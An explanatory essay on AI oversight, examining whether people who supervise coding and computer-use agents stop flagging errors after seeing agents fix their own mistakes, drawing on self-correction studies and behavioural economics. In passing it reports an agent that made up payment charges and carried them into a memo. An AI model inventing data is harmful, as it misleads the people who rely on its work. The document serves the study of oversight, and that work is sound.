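# Do human overseers learn to stop flagging AI errors that usually correct themselves?

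## What it means to stop flagging an error that may correct itself

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in many steps, such as reading a file or web page or issuing a command, and uses the result of each step to pick the next. Agents make mistakes and repair many of them without help. An overseer is anyone who watches, reviews or labels an AI system's work and can object to it. Overseers who see agents repair their own mistakes may learn that objecting is a waste of effort, but other mistakes stay in the work until somebody objects.

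Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to change how a web shop calculates shipping costs. The agent edits the wrong file, one with a similar name. The developer notices, writes "wrong file" in a log that the agent does not read, and waits. Two steps later the agent runs a test, finds that nothing has changed, reverts the edit and opens the right file. Much the same thing happens thirty times over the following weeks, and at some point the developer stops writing in the log. The next time, the agent does not revert the mistaken edit, and it stays in the code.

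The developer is invented, but the situation is ordinary. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57% said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. As reasons for stepping in, 51% said the agent had changed more than they asked for, and 35% said it was about to modify files it should not touch.

Self-correction means the system resolves its own error in later steps without outside help. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, call this self-recovery and give a recorded example. An agent searching for flights clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem one step later, and three steps after that it reopened the airline's page to resume the search. Agents in their data recovered from about half of the errors, and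 the median time from error to recovery was two steps on computer-use tasks and three on web tasks. A system's self-correction rate, r, is the share of its errors that it resolves by itself. An error that it does not resolve by itself is a persisting error.

Past errors can be a poor guide to the next one. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a recorded coding session in which an agent tried to read a script through a wrong path, and the read failed. Later the same agent reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already inspected source code containing that step. A failed read produces an error message that the agent can react to, but a false belief about the code may not. A developer who has watched an agent correct thirty bad paths has therefore learned little about whether it will correct a false belief.

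### Four reasons for silence

The developer could have said nothing about the thirty-first edit for four different reasons. They may have missed it because it scrolled past while they were answering email. They may have noticed it and had good reason to expect the agent to revert it, but been unlucky. They may have noticed it and waited out of habit, without asking whether it resembled the earlier edits. Or they may have suspected that the edit would stay and could not be bothered to write it down.

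Learned non-intervention means that people flag errors or intervene less often because they have seen earlier errors correct themselves. It is harmful only when they wait out of habit. A developer with good judgment has also learned from the thirty cases, but still decides whether to stay silent based on what the error looks like. Inattention and indifference can arise in someone who has never seen an agent correct itself, and they need different remedies.

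An overseer who decides to wait and one who waits from habit look the same when the error appears, but only the first goes back to check whether it was corrected. Duan and colleagues treat waiting as a decision that the overseer revisits at every further step, as the record of the agent's work grows. A developer who waits in this way looks again two steps later and speaks up if the edit is still there.

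The number of flags alone does not show which of the four reasons led someone to flag less. If the developer made twenty log entries in the first week and four in the sixth, any of the four could be the cause, or the agent may have improved. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose tracking how often people disagree with an agent, because a decline may show growing acquiescence rather than a better agent. But a better agent would produce the same decline. Counts of interventions are also hard to interpret. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) warns that rare interventions do not by themselves show that the system needs to be reconfigured.

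Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, goes some way further. It needs two rates: H, the share of real errors that the overseer flags, and F, the share of sound steps that the overseer wrongly flags. Writing Z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, the theory defines

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)  and  c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)].

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a person tells errors from sound work. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence of a problem the person needs before flagging it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies both measures to overseers that are language models. The hypothetical figures below show three ways a developer who used to flag 80% of errors might come to flag 50%.

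| What changed | Errors flagged (H) | Sound steps flagged (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Wants more evidence before objecting | 50% | 2% | 2.12 | 1.06 |
| Tells errors from sound work less well | 50% | 33% | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Looks at only five steps in eight | 50% | 6% | 1.53 | 0.77 |

Someone who counted only the flagged errors would see the same fall in all three cases. As the last row shows, when a person looks less often, they flag fewer errors and fewer sound steps, and the formulas count part of that drop as reluctance to flag. A rise in c therefore doesn't prove that the person saw the error and kept quiet. Even if they did, c doesn't show why, since good judgement, habit and indifference would all raise it.

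The measure is still useful because the amount of evidence people require can shift unnoticed. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people decide whether sets of sixteen words contained a given theme, some alone and some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received the AI's recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence than people working alone. In two of the three groups that got recommendations, this threshold also dropped between the ten practice rounds and the ten test rounds. Knowledge of the task made people better at telling real themes from false ones but had no effect on the threshold. The participants were looking for themes rather than an agent's mistakes, so the result applies to overseers only by analogy, but it shows that the threshold can shift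 within twenty rounds while overall accuracy stays about the same.

### The two jobs of a flag

Flagging an error means recording that something is wrong, whether or not anything stops. Intervening means changing what the system does next, by stopping it, correcting it or taking over. In the early cases the developer flagged errors without intervening, and by the end they did neither. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), however, counts flagging a case as an intervention, and defines human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks. Duan and colleagues separate flagging from intervening. Their detector first marks a step as an error or not, and a separate rule then chooses between waiting and intervening, so an error is still flagged when the decision is to wait.

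The separation matters because a flag serves two purposes. It can be used to stop the error, if someone acts in time, and to inform the system's developers, or a training process, that the error happened. Gaube and colleagues describe two layers of oversight that closely match these purposes. Real-time oversight halts or overrides a single output before it does harm, while systemic oversight looks across many tasks to recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system. When the agent reverts its own edit, there is nothing left for real-time oversight to correct. The thirty edits are still informative for systemic oversight. They may point to two files with easily confused names, or to a weakness in how the agent searches a project, and the same weakness may have caused the edit that stayed in.

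*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) similarly argues that, for systems such as robots, takeovers and corrective actions should be recorded separately, because taking control prevents harm while a corrective action provides something to learn from. Oversight can then increase even as takeovers decline, if people spend the time they save on corrections and audits.

Hospitals have long seen staff fix a problem and then fail to report it. In *Fix and forget or fix and report*, Hewitt and Chreim (2015) interviewed 40 staff at an Ontario teaching hospital about safety problems they could resolve on the spot. Most fixed the problem and reported nothing. In one case, a patient received short-acting insulin instead of the long-acting kind. Staff caught it early, the patient's blood sugar stayed normal, and the resident saw no need for a report. Nurses who found dry alcohol swabs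 opened packet after packet until they reached a wet one, and it took a while before anyone asked why the swabs were dry. The hospital staff made the repair themselves, whereas the developer in the coding case only watches one and so, if anything, has less reason to remember it.

One of the nurses also argued against reporting everything: "we would drown in paperwork if we did that". The objection is reasonable, because a thirtieth note about the same harmless mistake adds little to the twenty-ninth, and writing it leaves an overseer less attention for the rest. Software could keep some of the record instead, since the agent's own log contains the mistake and the repair. But in 172 of the 725 recoveries that Duan and colleagues examined, there was no identifiable moment at which the agent recognised its error. A program that searched logs for admissions of error would miss cases like these,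 while a person who saw the mistake could have marked it.

Training may also reinforce errors that developers stop flagging. Mitchell and colleagues point out that companies often evaluate deployed agents by signals such as how often users disapprove. A developer who stops objecting lowers that rate, and a training process that treats a lower rate as success will reinforce whatever the agent was doing.

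### Related terms

Alarm fatigue is the best-known phenomenon similar to the developer's silence. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications, found no agreed definition and proposed one. It defines alarm fatigue as what happens when repeated exposure to frequent alarms, or to alarms that call for no action, overloads staff and gradually dulls their response. Some alarms don't deserve a response because they are false, meaning they report a condition that is not there, for instance because a sensor has slipped. Others are non-actionable, meaning the condition is real but needs no treatment, often because it passes, such as a brief dip in oxygen that returns to normal within seconds (Lu, Kuo and colleagues, 2024, *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management*). *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*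 (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) notes that much research has classified alarms only as technically true or false, without considering whether they called for treatment.

An error that the agent later corrects resembles a non-actionable alarm because the problem was real but resolved without intervention. The parallel is limited, since a nurse responds to a machine's alarm, while the developer also has to notice the error and raise the alarm.

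Automation complacency affects whether a person notices an error. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines it as present when a person monitoring an automated system checks it less often than they should and performs worse as a result. It is more likely with highly reliable systems. A complacent developer misses the wrong-file edit that a developer with learned non-intervention would see and let go.

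Approval prompts and code review give people little experience of a coding agent correcting its own errors. People see that mainly when they watch the agent work. With an approval prompt, the agent asks for permission before it takes an action, such as running a command, so there is no error yet to correct. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to send these prompts by default, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the constant clicking led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Since August 2026, an automated check has done most of this work by default on several plans. In code review, a person reads finished changes before they enter a project, and by then the agent has usually removed the errors it caught.

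The last term is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its outputs. As *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets it out, people compare two outputs, y₁ and y₂, for the same input x and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model r_φ (no relation to the self-correction rate r), learns to predict their choices through

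P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r_φ(x, y₁) − r_φ(x, y₂) ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Further training then pushes the original model towards outputs with high predicted reward. Suppose a labeler compares two records of the shipping task, one clean and one with a wrong-file edit that the agent reverted. If labelers shrug and choose each about half the time, the formula fits best when both records earn the same reward, and the model gets no reason to avoid the detour.

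### What would count as evidence

The chance that an overseer flags an error is the product of two other chances:

P(flag) = P(notice) × P(flag, given that they noticed).

Learned non-intervention is a fall in the second factor. To show the harmful kind, a study would have to find that people flag fewer persisting errors after seeing other errors correct themselves, with noticing held constant. It could control for noticing by pausing the session to ask people what they have just seen, or by counting only errors they demonstrably looked at.

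Such a study also needs a comparison group that spends as long at the task and sees as many errors, but few or none that correct themselves. Without that group, tiredness and boredom would explain the fall in flagging just as well. The researchers must also know which errors would have persisted. Ordinary work seldom reveals this, because once the developer steps in, nobody finds out whether the agent would have reverted the edit. Researchers can avoid this problem by using recorded sessions that continue regardless of what the overseer does, or by seeding errors, which means placing known errors in the work to measure whether reviewers catch them.

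If overseers then flagged fewer of the errors that later corrected themselves but kept flagging those that persisted, they would have learned to tell the two apart. An equal drop in flags for both would suggest habit, though how much harm that does would depend on the consequences of waiting.

A large 2026 test produced striking evidence that still falls short of this standard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent, and that one approval prompt partway through each session displayed a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The command was a planted error and nothing suggested that it would undo itself, so this is the right outcome to measure. But the earlier prompts were mostly routine requests, not errors that corrected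 themselves. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people at different points in their sessions. The approval records also don't show whether testers read the command before approving it.

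## How often AI agents correct their own errors

Leaving an agent's error unflagged does little harm if the agent is about to fix it. How often agents fix their own errors depends heavily on the error, with measured rates from 0% to 98%. In the fullest count from undisturbed runs, Duan and colleagues found 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs. The agents had resolved 725 of those errors (52%) by the end of the run.

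### The ReInBench records

Duan and colleagues' dataset, ReInBench, includes 986 runs in which an agent operated a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard, browsing the web, editing documents and spreadsheets, or moving material between programs. The agent was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about two thirds of these runs and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the rest. In the other 273 runs, GPT-5 carried out tasks on websites. All the runs are benchmark recordings made without human help, so they show what agents do when left alone. All four models are old by late-2026 standards.

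Two newer language models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, first reviewed the runs separately and marked errors. Three researchers then checked every mark by hand. Where the models' labels differed, the researchers reread the whole run and discussed it until they agreed. The researchers could see the models' labels and explanations while checking, which may have influenced them.

For each error, the annotators looked for three moments. Onset is the first step at which the error appears. Recognition is the first step at which the agent acknowledges that something is wrong or tries to fix it. Recovery is the first step at which the recorded state meets a criterion, set for that particular error, showing that the error or its obstacle is gone. The agent can recover by undoing the mistake or by getting around it by another valid route. Several failed repairs count as part of the same error, but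 a mistake that returns after a successful repair counts as a new one. An error that is still unresolved when the recording stops counts as persisting.

On desktop tasks, the agents corrected 659 of 1,202 errors, a self-correction rate r of 54.8%. On web tasks, they corrected 66 of 201, or 32.8%. Some of the gap may arise because the web recordings contain no screenshots, so annotators could count an error as corrected only if the logged feedback or page data confirmed it. The web agent also ran on a different model, and self-correction rates differed considerably between models even on the same kind of task.

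| Model | Runs | Errors | Self-corrected | Persisting errors per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (desktop) | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (desktop) | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 35 |
| Kimi K2.5 (desktop) | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 31 |
| GPT-5 (web) | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 49 |

The last column, calculated from the other three, shows why r alone is a poor measure of risk. Kimi K2.5 corrected a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it made fewer errors and left slightly fewer uncorrected.

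On tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Sonnet 4.5 corrected 64.4% of its errors and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 43.8%, so harder tasks do not explain the gap between the two Claude models. The models also succeeded on different tasks. Among the tasks where at least one model corrected all its errors, all three did so on only 7.8%, and only one did so on 52.9%. A developer who has learned which errors one model can correct would have to learn this again after switching to another.

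The typical correction took two or three steps. Recognition usually took about one step, and after recognising a desktop error, agents fixed it within two more steps in 73.3% of cases. But the slowest corrections took 78 steps on desktop tasks and 48 on web tasks, so an overseer cannot tell after a short wait that an error will persist.

Agents sometimes recover from an error without any sign that they have noticed it, which accounts for 172 recoveries, almost a quarter of the total. Duan and colleagues describe a shopping agent that has already established that one product is over budget and another meets every requirement. It keeps switching between the two pages, learns nothing new, and eventually just picks the right product.

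### What one correction says about the rest of the run

Duan and colleagues found that agents that had corrected one error were more likely to correct the next if it was of the same type. They examined 613 pairs of errors in which the agent had corrected the first before the second began. The agent corrected 76.0% of second errors of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field again, and 47.5% of those of a different type, such as using a wrong file path after typing into the wrong field. The latter rate was slightly below the 52% for all errors.

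Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse a repair that has worked. The numbers could also mean that some types of mistake are easy to fix, so an agent that fixes one will usually fix another like it. Either way, an overseer can take a correction as a fairly good sign that the agent will correct errors of the same kind in the same run, but as almost no evidence about other kinds.

Seeing an agent correct an error is also a weak guide to whether it will complete the task. ReInBench contains 727 runs with at least one error. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they corrected every error, 18.0% of those where they corrected some, and 20.6% of those where they corrected none. A run needs at least two errors to fall into the middle group, so those tasks were probably harder, and the comparison may understate the benefit of correcting some errors. Even so, a developer who sees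 the agent revert a wrong edit to the shipping code learns little about whether the new calculation will work.

### Why other studies find different rates

People who work with agents every day remember a much lower rate of self-correction. *Atria Dawn* (2026) describes how developers built an AI model of that name with the help of AI agents. For each of 588 tasks, participants recalled the most consequential difficulty. The agent had overcome it alone in 23.0% of cases, people had stepped in in 76.0%, and 1.0% remained unresolved.

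That is less than half the desktop rate in ReInBench, but the survey asked about different errors. Someone recalling the worst difficulty in a task is unlikely to name a bad path that the agent corrected two steps later. Some of the 76.0% may also have needed no help, but others clearly did. In 35.2% of cases people added context or clarified the requirements, and an agent cannot work out a requirement that exists only in its user's head. In another 34.7% they diagnosed the problem or changed the method, and in only 0.7% they took over the work.

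AI agents seldom recover from serious errors without help. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) identified the mistake that caused each of 619 failed runs on long desktop tasks, then restarted the agent at points from right after the mistake to 25 steps later. Claude Opus 4.8 completed the task from 23.7% of its starting points, GPT 5.5 from 21.7% and Kimi-K3 from 12.0%. None of the six models tested completed any task when restarted 25 steps after the mistake. The study included only failed runs, so it left out every mistake that an agent had corrected in time to finish. GPT 5.5 completed 85.0% of the same tasks from a clean start, so its failures were the difficult cases that remained.

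Most of these mistakes also produced no visible sign. In one run, an agent skipped seven real automatic-payment records at step 14 and made up the charges instead. The invented figures ended up in a saved memo and, fifty steps later, in a draft post. Agents noticed a problem in only 20% to 38% of the restarts, depending on the model.

Error messages can greatly affect how often agents correct their errors. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) deliberately made tool calls fail for five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. When the call itself was wrong, such as an amount written as "40 gallons" where the tool needed a number, the agents recovered in roughly 80% to 98% of trials. They never recovered when the session lacked a permission and the message stated only that cause, although logging in again would have solved the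 problem.

The wording of the error message also affected recovery. When a login had expired, the agents recovered in 82% of trials if the message gave only the cause. When Xu and Wu added an instruction to run a terminal command, which these agents could not do, recovery fell to 45%. For GPT-6 Astra, it fell from 75% to 6%. A developer who has learned to trust an agent to handle failed calls could be wrong to do so after someone rewrites an error message.

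Studies also disagree about what counts as a correction. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested twelve models on errors that had changed stored data, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line. The tool returns a success message in such cases, so nothing prompts the model to check its work. Resuming the run just after the error, GPT-6.1-sol corrected it without help 21% of the time, and no other model did so more than 3% of the time. GPT-6.1-sol made a complete recovery, which also required finishing the task and telling the user, if there was one, about the error, in only 16% of runs. Some of the errors could not be fixed, which lowers all these figures.

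Checking only whether tasks were completed would have missed many of the errors. In one set of tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the benchmark's success check still contained the original error, in some cases a duplicate payment. Dokme and colleagues also varied what they told the agent. Telling GPT-6.1-sol only that an earlier action had been wrong left its correction rate at 21%, while giving it a repair plan raised the rate to 43%. Telling an agent that it made an error without saying what is wrong may therefore achieve very little.

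Agents leave errors uncorrected partly because they do not try to return to an earlier state. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) steered desktop agents off course and let them continue. The agents rarely restored the earlier state, but success rose more than tenfold when the instructions named that state and asked the agents to return to it.

The newest models still often recover from errors that cause an obvious failure. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon completed 16 of 28 robot planning tasks (57%) in which its code or commands had failed at some point, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 48 of 105 (46%). These rates are close to the desktop rate in ReInBench, but they measure completed tasks rather than corrected errors, so they cannot show whether r has risen since the older models.

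### Telling in advance which errors will persist

A middling average rate of self-correction would do little harm if an overseer could tell, when an error occurred, whether it would persist. Duan and colleagues built a program called ReCoF to predict this in five steps.

1. ReCoF receives the task goal and up to five steps of the run, ending at the error. These include the agent's reasoning, its actions, the feedback and any screenshots, but nothing from later in the run.
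2. Existing neural networks convert the text, the images and the two combined into lists of numbers, some of which describe how the situation has just changed.
3. A set of classifiers, trained on 559 earlier errors with known outcomes, turns these numbers into scores s₁, s₂ and so on. A higher score means that the error looks more likely to persist.
4. A separate language model reads the recent steps and gives a verdict, a, which is 1 if it expects the error to persist and 0 if it expects a correction.
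5. A formula combines the scores and the verdict into one probability, q. If q reaches a cut-off chosen for that agent's model, ReCoF predicts that the error will persist.

Leaving out some rescaling, the formula is

q = σ( b + u·a + Σⱼ [wⱼ + (2a − 1)·vⱼ]·sⱼ ),

where σ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Duan and colleagues fitted the weights u, wⱼ and vⱼ on a further 228 errors, along with b, which depends on the agent's model. The term 2a − 1 equals +1 or −1, so each score gets the weight wⱼ + vⱼ if the language model expects the error to persist and wⱼ − vⱼ if it does not. The verdict thus changes how much each classifier counts, as well as adding its own vote.

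On 238 new errors, ReCoF identified 74.7% of the persisting errors made by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64.4% of those made by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 58.9% of those made by Kimi K2.5. About three in ten of the errors it predicted would persist corrected themselves. The language model alone identified fewer of the persisting errors, between 44% and 57%, so past outcomes help predict which errors will persist.

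These percentages are based on few cases, since they imply only 53, 23 and 18 persisting errors for the three models. ReCoF is also given the step at which the error occurred, an advantage over somebody watching a live run. Duan and colleagues did not test people on the same task, so an experienced developer might do better or worse. But an overseer who stayed silent whenever ReCoF predicted a correction would miss between a quarter and two fifths of the errors that needed intervention.

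### When stepping in does damage

Correctly predicting that an agent will fail is not enough to justify interrupting it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, called a critic, to predict whether an agent's run would fail. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic rated the step from the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time. Whenever it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

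On questions that require several facts, intervening cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64.0% to 38.5% at best, while GLM-4.7's fell by zero to four percentage points. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when undoing a single action could make an agent abandon an answer that was already correct.

Vasudev and colleagues explain the result with a simple balance. Let p be the share of runs that fail if left alone, g the share of those that the intervention rescues, and h the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. Then

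change in success rate = p·g − (1 − p)·h,

which is positive only if p > h/(g + h). In a pilot on simulated household tasks, the intervention rescued about 12% of failing runs and ruined about 56% of successful ones, so it could help only if more than 82% of runs were failing. About 89% were, and in the full test the best-supported gain was 2.8 percentage points. On the question-answering tasks, even a perfect critic that interrupted only doomed runs would have added just 4 to 8 points.

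An undo or a general warning is cruder help than the missing facts that people supplied in the Atria Dawn project, and more specific guidance works better. In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) took 200 moments when their software had detected a failure and continued each run twice, once with guidance about that failure and once without. The agent, which used the small model Qwen3.5-9B, recovered within ten steps in 33.5% of cases without guidance and in 60.5% with it. It recovered either way in 55 cases, only with guidance in 66 and only without it in 12. The final score was better with guidance in 74 cases, worse in 25 and the same in 101.

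Guidance also has to come at the right moment. When Ji and colleagues removed the check on whether the agent needed help, its average score on a shopping test fell to 0.136, below the 0.170 it earned with no help. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system used in developers' everyday coding sessions at Meta. The agent had sometimes already recovered by the time delayed guidance arrived.

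An overseer who wants to intervene must therefore predict both whether the error will persist and whether the planned response will help. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a program that estimates both for one kind of repair, which gives the agent a fresh look at its surroundings. Used selectively, the repair raised success on simulated household tasks from 70.33% to 73.33%, and the program never interrupted a run in which the agent's information was correct. All the harm in these experiments came from interventions that changed what the agent did next, which a flag alone does not do.

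## When silence is reasonable and how experience distorts it

Even a flag takes time, which an overseer who has noticed an error has to weigh against the damage silence might do.

### The cost of one flag

Suppose that flagging costs c minutes, that the error costs L minutes of later work if it persists, and that somebody always acts on a flag in time to prevent that loss. The error persists with probability 1 − r, so silence costs (1 − r)L on average. The overseer should flag when

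c < (1 − r)L,  or equivalently  r < 1 − c/L.

If flagging an error takes two minutes and leaving it uncorrected would waste an hour, the developer should flag it unless the agent corrects more than 96.7% of such errors itself. If the error would take only three minutes to fix later, the developer should flag it only when the agent corrects fewer than a third. Duan and colleagues measured a self-correction rate of about half. At that rate, a two-minute flag saves time on average if the uncorrected error would waste more than about four minutes.

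Overseers can therefore often reasonably stay silent about small slips by the agents in the data. For an error that could waste an hour, silence is reasonable only if the agent corrects such errors far more often than any of those models did on average. For an error that could waste ten hours, the agent would need to correct itself at least 99.7% of the time.

### Waiting and looking again

The overseer can also wait a few steps and then check whether the error is still there. An error that persists then takes more work to fix, because the agent may have built on it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and editing images. When the final result looked wrong, the participants usually went back through the run to find the faulty step, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything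 from there.

Let g be the extra repair cost caused by the delay, and q the chance that the overseer does look again. If the agent corrects the error, waiting costs nothing. If it doesn't, an overseer who looks again pays c + g and one who forgets pays L, so

expected cost of waiting = (1 − r)[q(c + g) + (1 − q)L].

The table uses c = 2, g = 1 and L = 60. Flagging at once costs 2 minutes in every case.

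| Chance of looking again (q) | Cost of waiting, r = 55% | Cost of waiting, r = 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.35 min | 0.15 min |
| 90% | 3.9 min | 0.4 min |
| 50% | 14.2 min | 1.6 min |
| 0% | 27 min | 3 min |

When r is 55%, waiting is the better choice only for an overseer who remembers to take the second look more than 97% of the time. Even that threshold is too low, because the formula leaves out the time the look takes. If the look takes longer than 39 seconds, flagging at once is better even for someone who never forgets.

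With r at 95%, an overseer can forget half of the second looks and still come out slightly ahead. But they get very little practice at noticing the harm from forgetting, because 19 times out of 20 there isn't any.

Zhou and colleagues observed something close to forgetting to recheck a mistake. In three of the eight trials with a cooking game, participants realised that the result was wrong but could not find the first error. They explained that they had passed over the mistake because the agent had carried on after it and they had expected the agent to correct itself. They were reviewing a finished run, so they had no reason to wait for a correction. Three trials are too few to show how common this is, and the study did not test whether earlier corrections had created the expectation.

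The same researchers built a model that schedules when an agent should ask its user to check the work. It assumes that once a step goes wrong, every later step is wrong until a person intervenes. For agents that often correct themselves, this assumption exaggerates the benefit of checking early.

### Who benefits from a flag

Flags can also save colleagues time or help the agent's developers fix a recurring fault. If this is worth V minutes to other people, the rule that counts everyone's time is to flag when

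c < (1 − r)L + V.

V does not shrink as r rises, because a corrected error can be as informative as a persisting one.

Suppose r is 97% and an error that persists wastes an hour of the developer's time. By staying silent, the developer loses 1.8 minutes on average, less than the two minutes a flag would take, so they say nothing. If a flag would also save each of twenty colleagues three seconds, V is one minute and flagging would save 2.8 minutes in total. The developer therefore flags too little even with a perfect estimate of r. Economists call the effect on the colleagues an externality.

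The gap widens when L also falls on someone else. A reviewer who checks changes to another team's project spends two minutes on the flag but may bear only a tenth of the damage. For an error that could waste an hour, that reviewer has a personal reason to flag only when r is below 66.7%, although the organisation's potential loss is unchanged.

Even an overseer who waits and always looks again can flag too few errors. In the example with r at 55%, waiting saves this overseer 0.65 minutes but leaves no record of the errors that the agent corrects. If a record is worth more than about 1.2 minutes to other people, flagging at once is better overall. A new record is usually worth less as similar ones accumulate.

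Other people's carelessness can also weaken the reason to be careful. In *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions* (Plonsky, Roth and Erev, 2021), groups of four played a repeated game with a reckless option and a responsible one. The reckless option, which had a neutral label, gave a 98% chance of gaining 1 point and a 2% chance of losing 60, an average loss of 0.22 points. The responsible option paid 0 if nobody in the group was reckless, but if anyone was, it also carried a 2% chance of losing 60 points.

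Players knew all these odds and chose the reckless option 91% of the time. Part of this makes sense, because once one player is reckless, the responsible option loses 1.20 points on average and the reckless option loses less. In a second version, the researchers added an option that gave 2 points about nine times in ten but otherwise brought a heavy loss. Players chose it 62% of the time, although it was riskier than the responsible option and worse on average whatever the other players did. A preference for the option that usually gives the most points can explain that choice, but the other players' behaviour cannot.

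### What overseers learn from their own flags

Most flags appear to achieve nothing. If a developer writes "wrong file" in a log and the agent then reverts its edit, the note looks like wasted effort. If the developer stops the agent instead, they never find out whether it would have reverted the edit on its own, so a stop that saved an hour looks the same as an unnecessary one.

Intervening also biases what an overseer learns. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, 50 that look minor and 50 that look serious. Left alone, it would correct 90% of the minor ones and 20% of the serious ones, or 55% overall. A developer who stops the agent whenever an error looks serious sees only how the minor ones turn out, so the self-correction rate they observe is 90%. If they apply that rate to serious errors, they will let too many pass. Flagging an error without affecting the run avoids this bias, because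 the overseer can still see whether the agent corrects it.

But people neglect rare losses even when they see every outcome. In *Click Or Skip* (Roth, Wänke and Erev, 2016), 48 participants had 100 chances to press "Check" or "Continue". Checking always lost them 1 point, but in one trial out of ten it prevented a loss of 11 points. In the flagging rule, r was 90%, c was 1 and L was 11, so silence lost 1.1 points on average and checking was slightly better. Participants did not know these numbers at the start, but after each trial they saw what both buttons would have earned.

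On the first trial, 71% of participants checked. That fell to 54% on the second and 23% on the third, and the average over all 100 trials was 41%. Roth and colleagues could predict most of this with a simple model in which people recall between one and nine earlier trials and pick the button that did better in them. So few trials often include no loss, which makes "Continue" look better.

The stakes were tiny, which limits how far the result applies to overseers. Someone who never checked would have ended up with about ten points fewer than someone who always did, a difference worth roughly five US cents. People might stay attentive for longer if an error could lose them a day's work.

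Experience can also make people check too much. In another experiment by Roth and colleagues, checking had a 90% chance of gaining 1 point and a 10% chance of losing 10, so it lost points on average. Participants still checked 64% of the time, which boredom or laziness would not explain. People seem to respond to how often checking gains something, and flagging is seldom useful when an agent corrects most of its own errors.

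Another experiment tested two ways to encourage checking in a task where the checking rate was 18%. Cutting the cost of checking to a fifth raised the rate to 27%. Adding a small bonus instead raised it to 60%. The bonus improved the average payoff by the same amount as the cost cut, but it made checking the best option in three out of four trials. If overseers behave similarly, making flags visibly worthwhile will help more than providing a faster way to flag errors.

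#### Odds that people read and odds that they experience

People treat rare losses differently when they read the odds than when they learn them by trial. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students choices between gambles. Half read the odds. The others pressed buttons to draw sample outcomes for as long as they liked, then made one choice for real money.

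One problem closely resembles the decision to flag. Participants could accept a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32, which corresponds to r = 90%, c = 3 and L = 32. The certain loss is slightly better on average, and 64% of those who read the odds chose it, compared with 28% of those who sampled. Hertwig and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Barron and Erev (2003), in which people chose repeatedly and saw the results. In that experiment, 63% preferred an 80% chance of 4 points to a certain 3, while 20% had done so in a study that described the odds.

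The same pattern appears outside the laboratory. Plonsky and colleagues recount a finding by Yechiam, Erev and Barron (2006) about car radios in Israel in the late 1990s. Most buyers of new cars paid extra for a radio with a removable front panel, which they could take with them to deter thieves. After two weeks, most had stopped removing it. Erev's summary of the research is that people are at first oversensitive to rare outcomes described to them, but feedback leads most to behave as if "it won't happen to me".

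Researchers disagree about why people underweight rare events when they learn from experience. One explanation is that they have seen too few outcomes. In the problem with the 32-point loss, twelve of the 25 students who sampled had seen the large loss less often than its odds implied, and all twelve took the gamble. Six of the other thirteen (46%) took it, not far from the 36% among students who read the odds. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that unlucky samples do not fully explain the effect.

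In the experiment by Roth and colleagues, a typical participant saw the rare loss about ten times over 100 trials and still checked too seldom. People may give more weight to recent outcomes. Among the students studied by Hertwig and colleagues, average payoffs in the second half of the samples predicted 75% of choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

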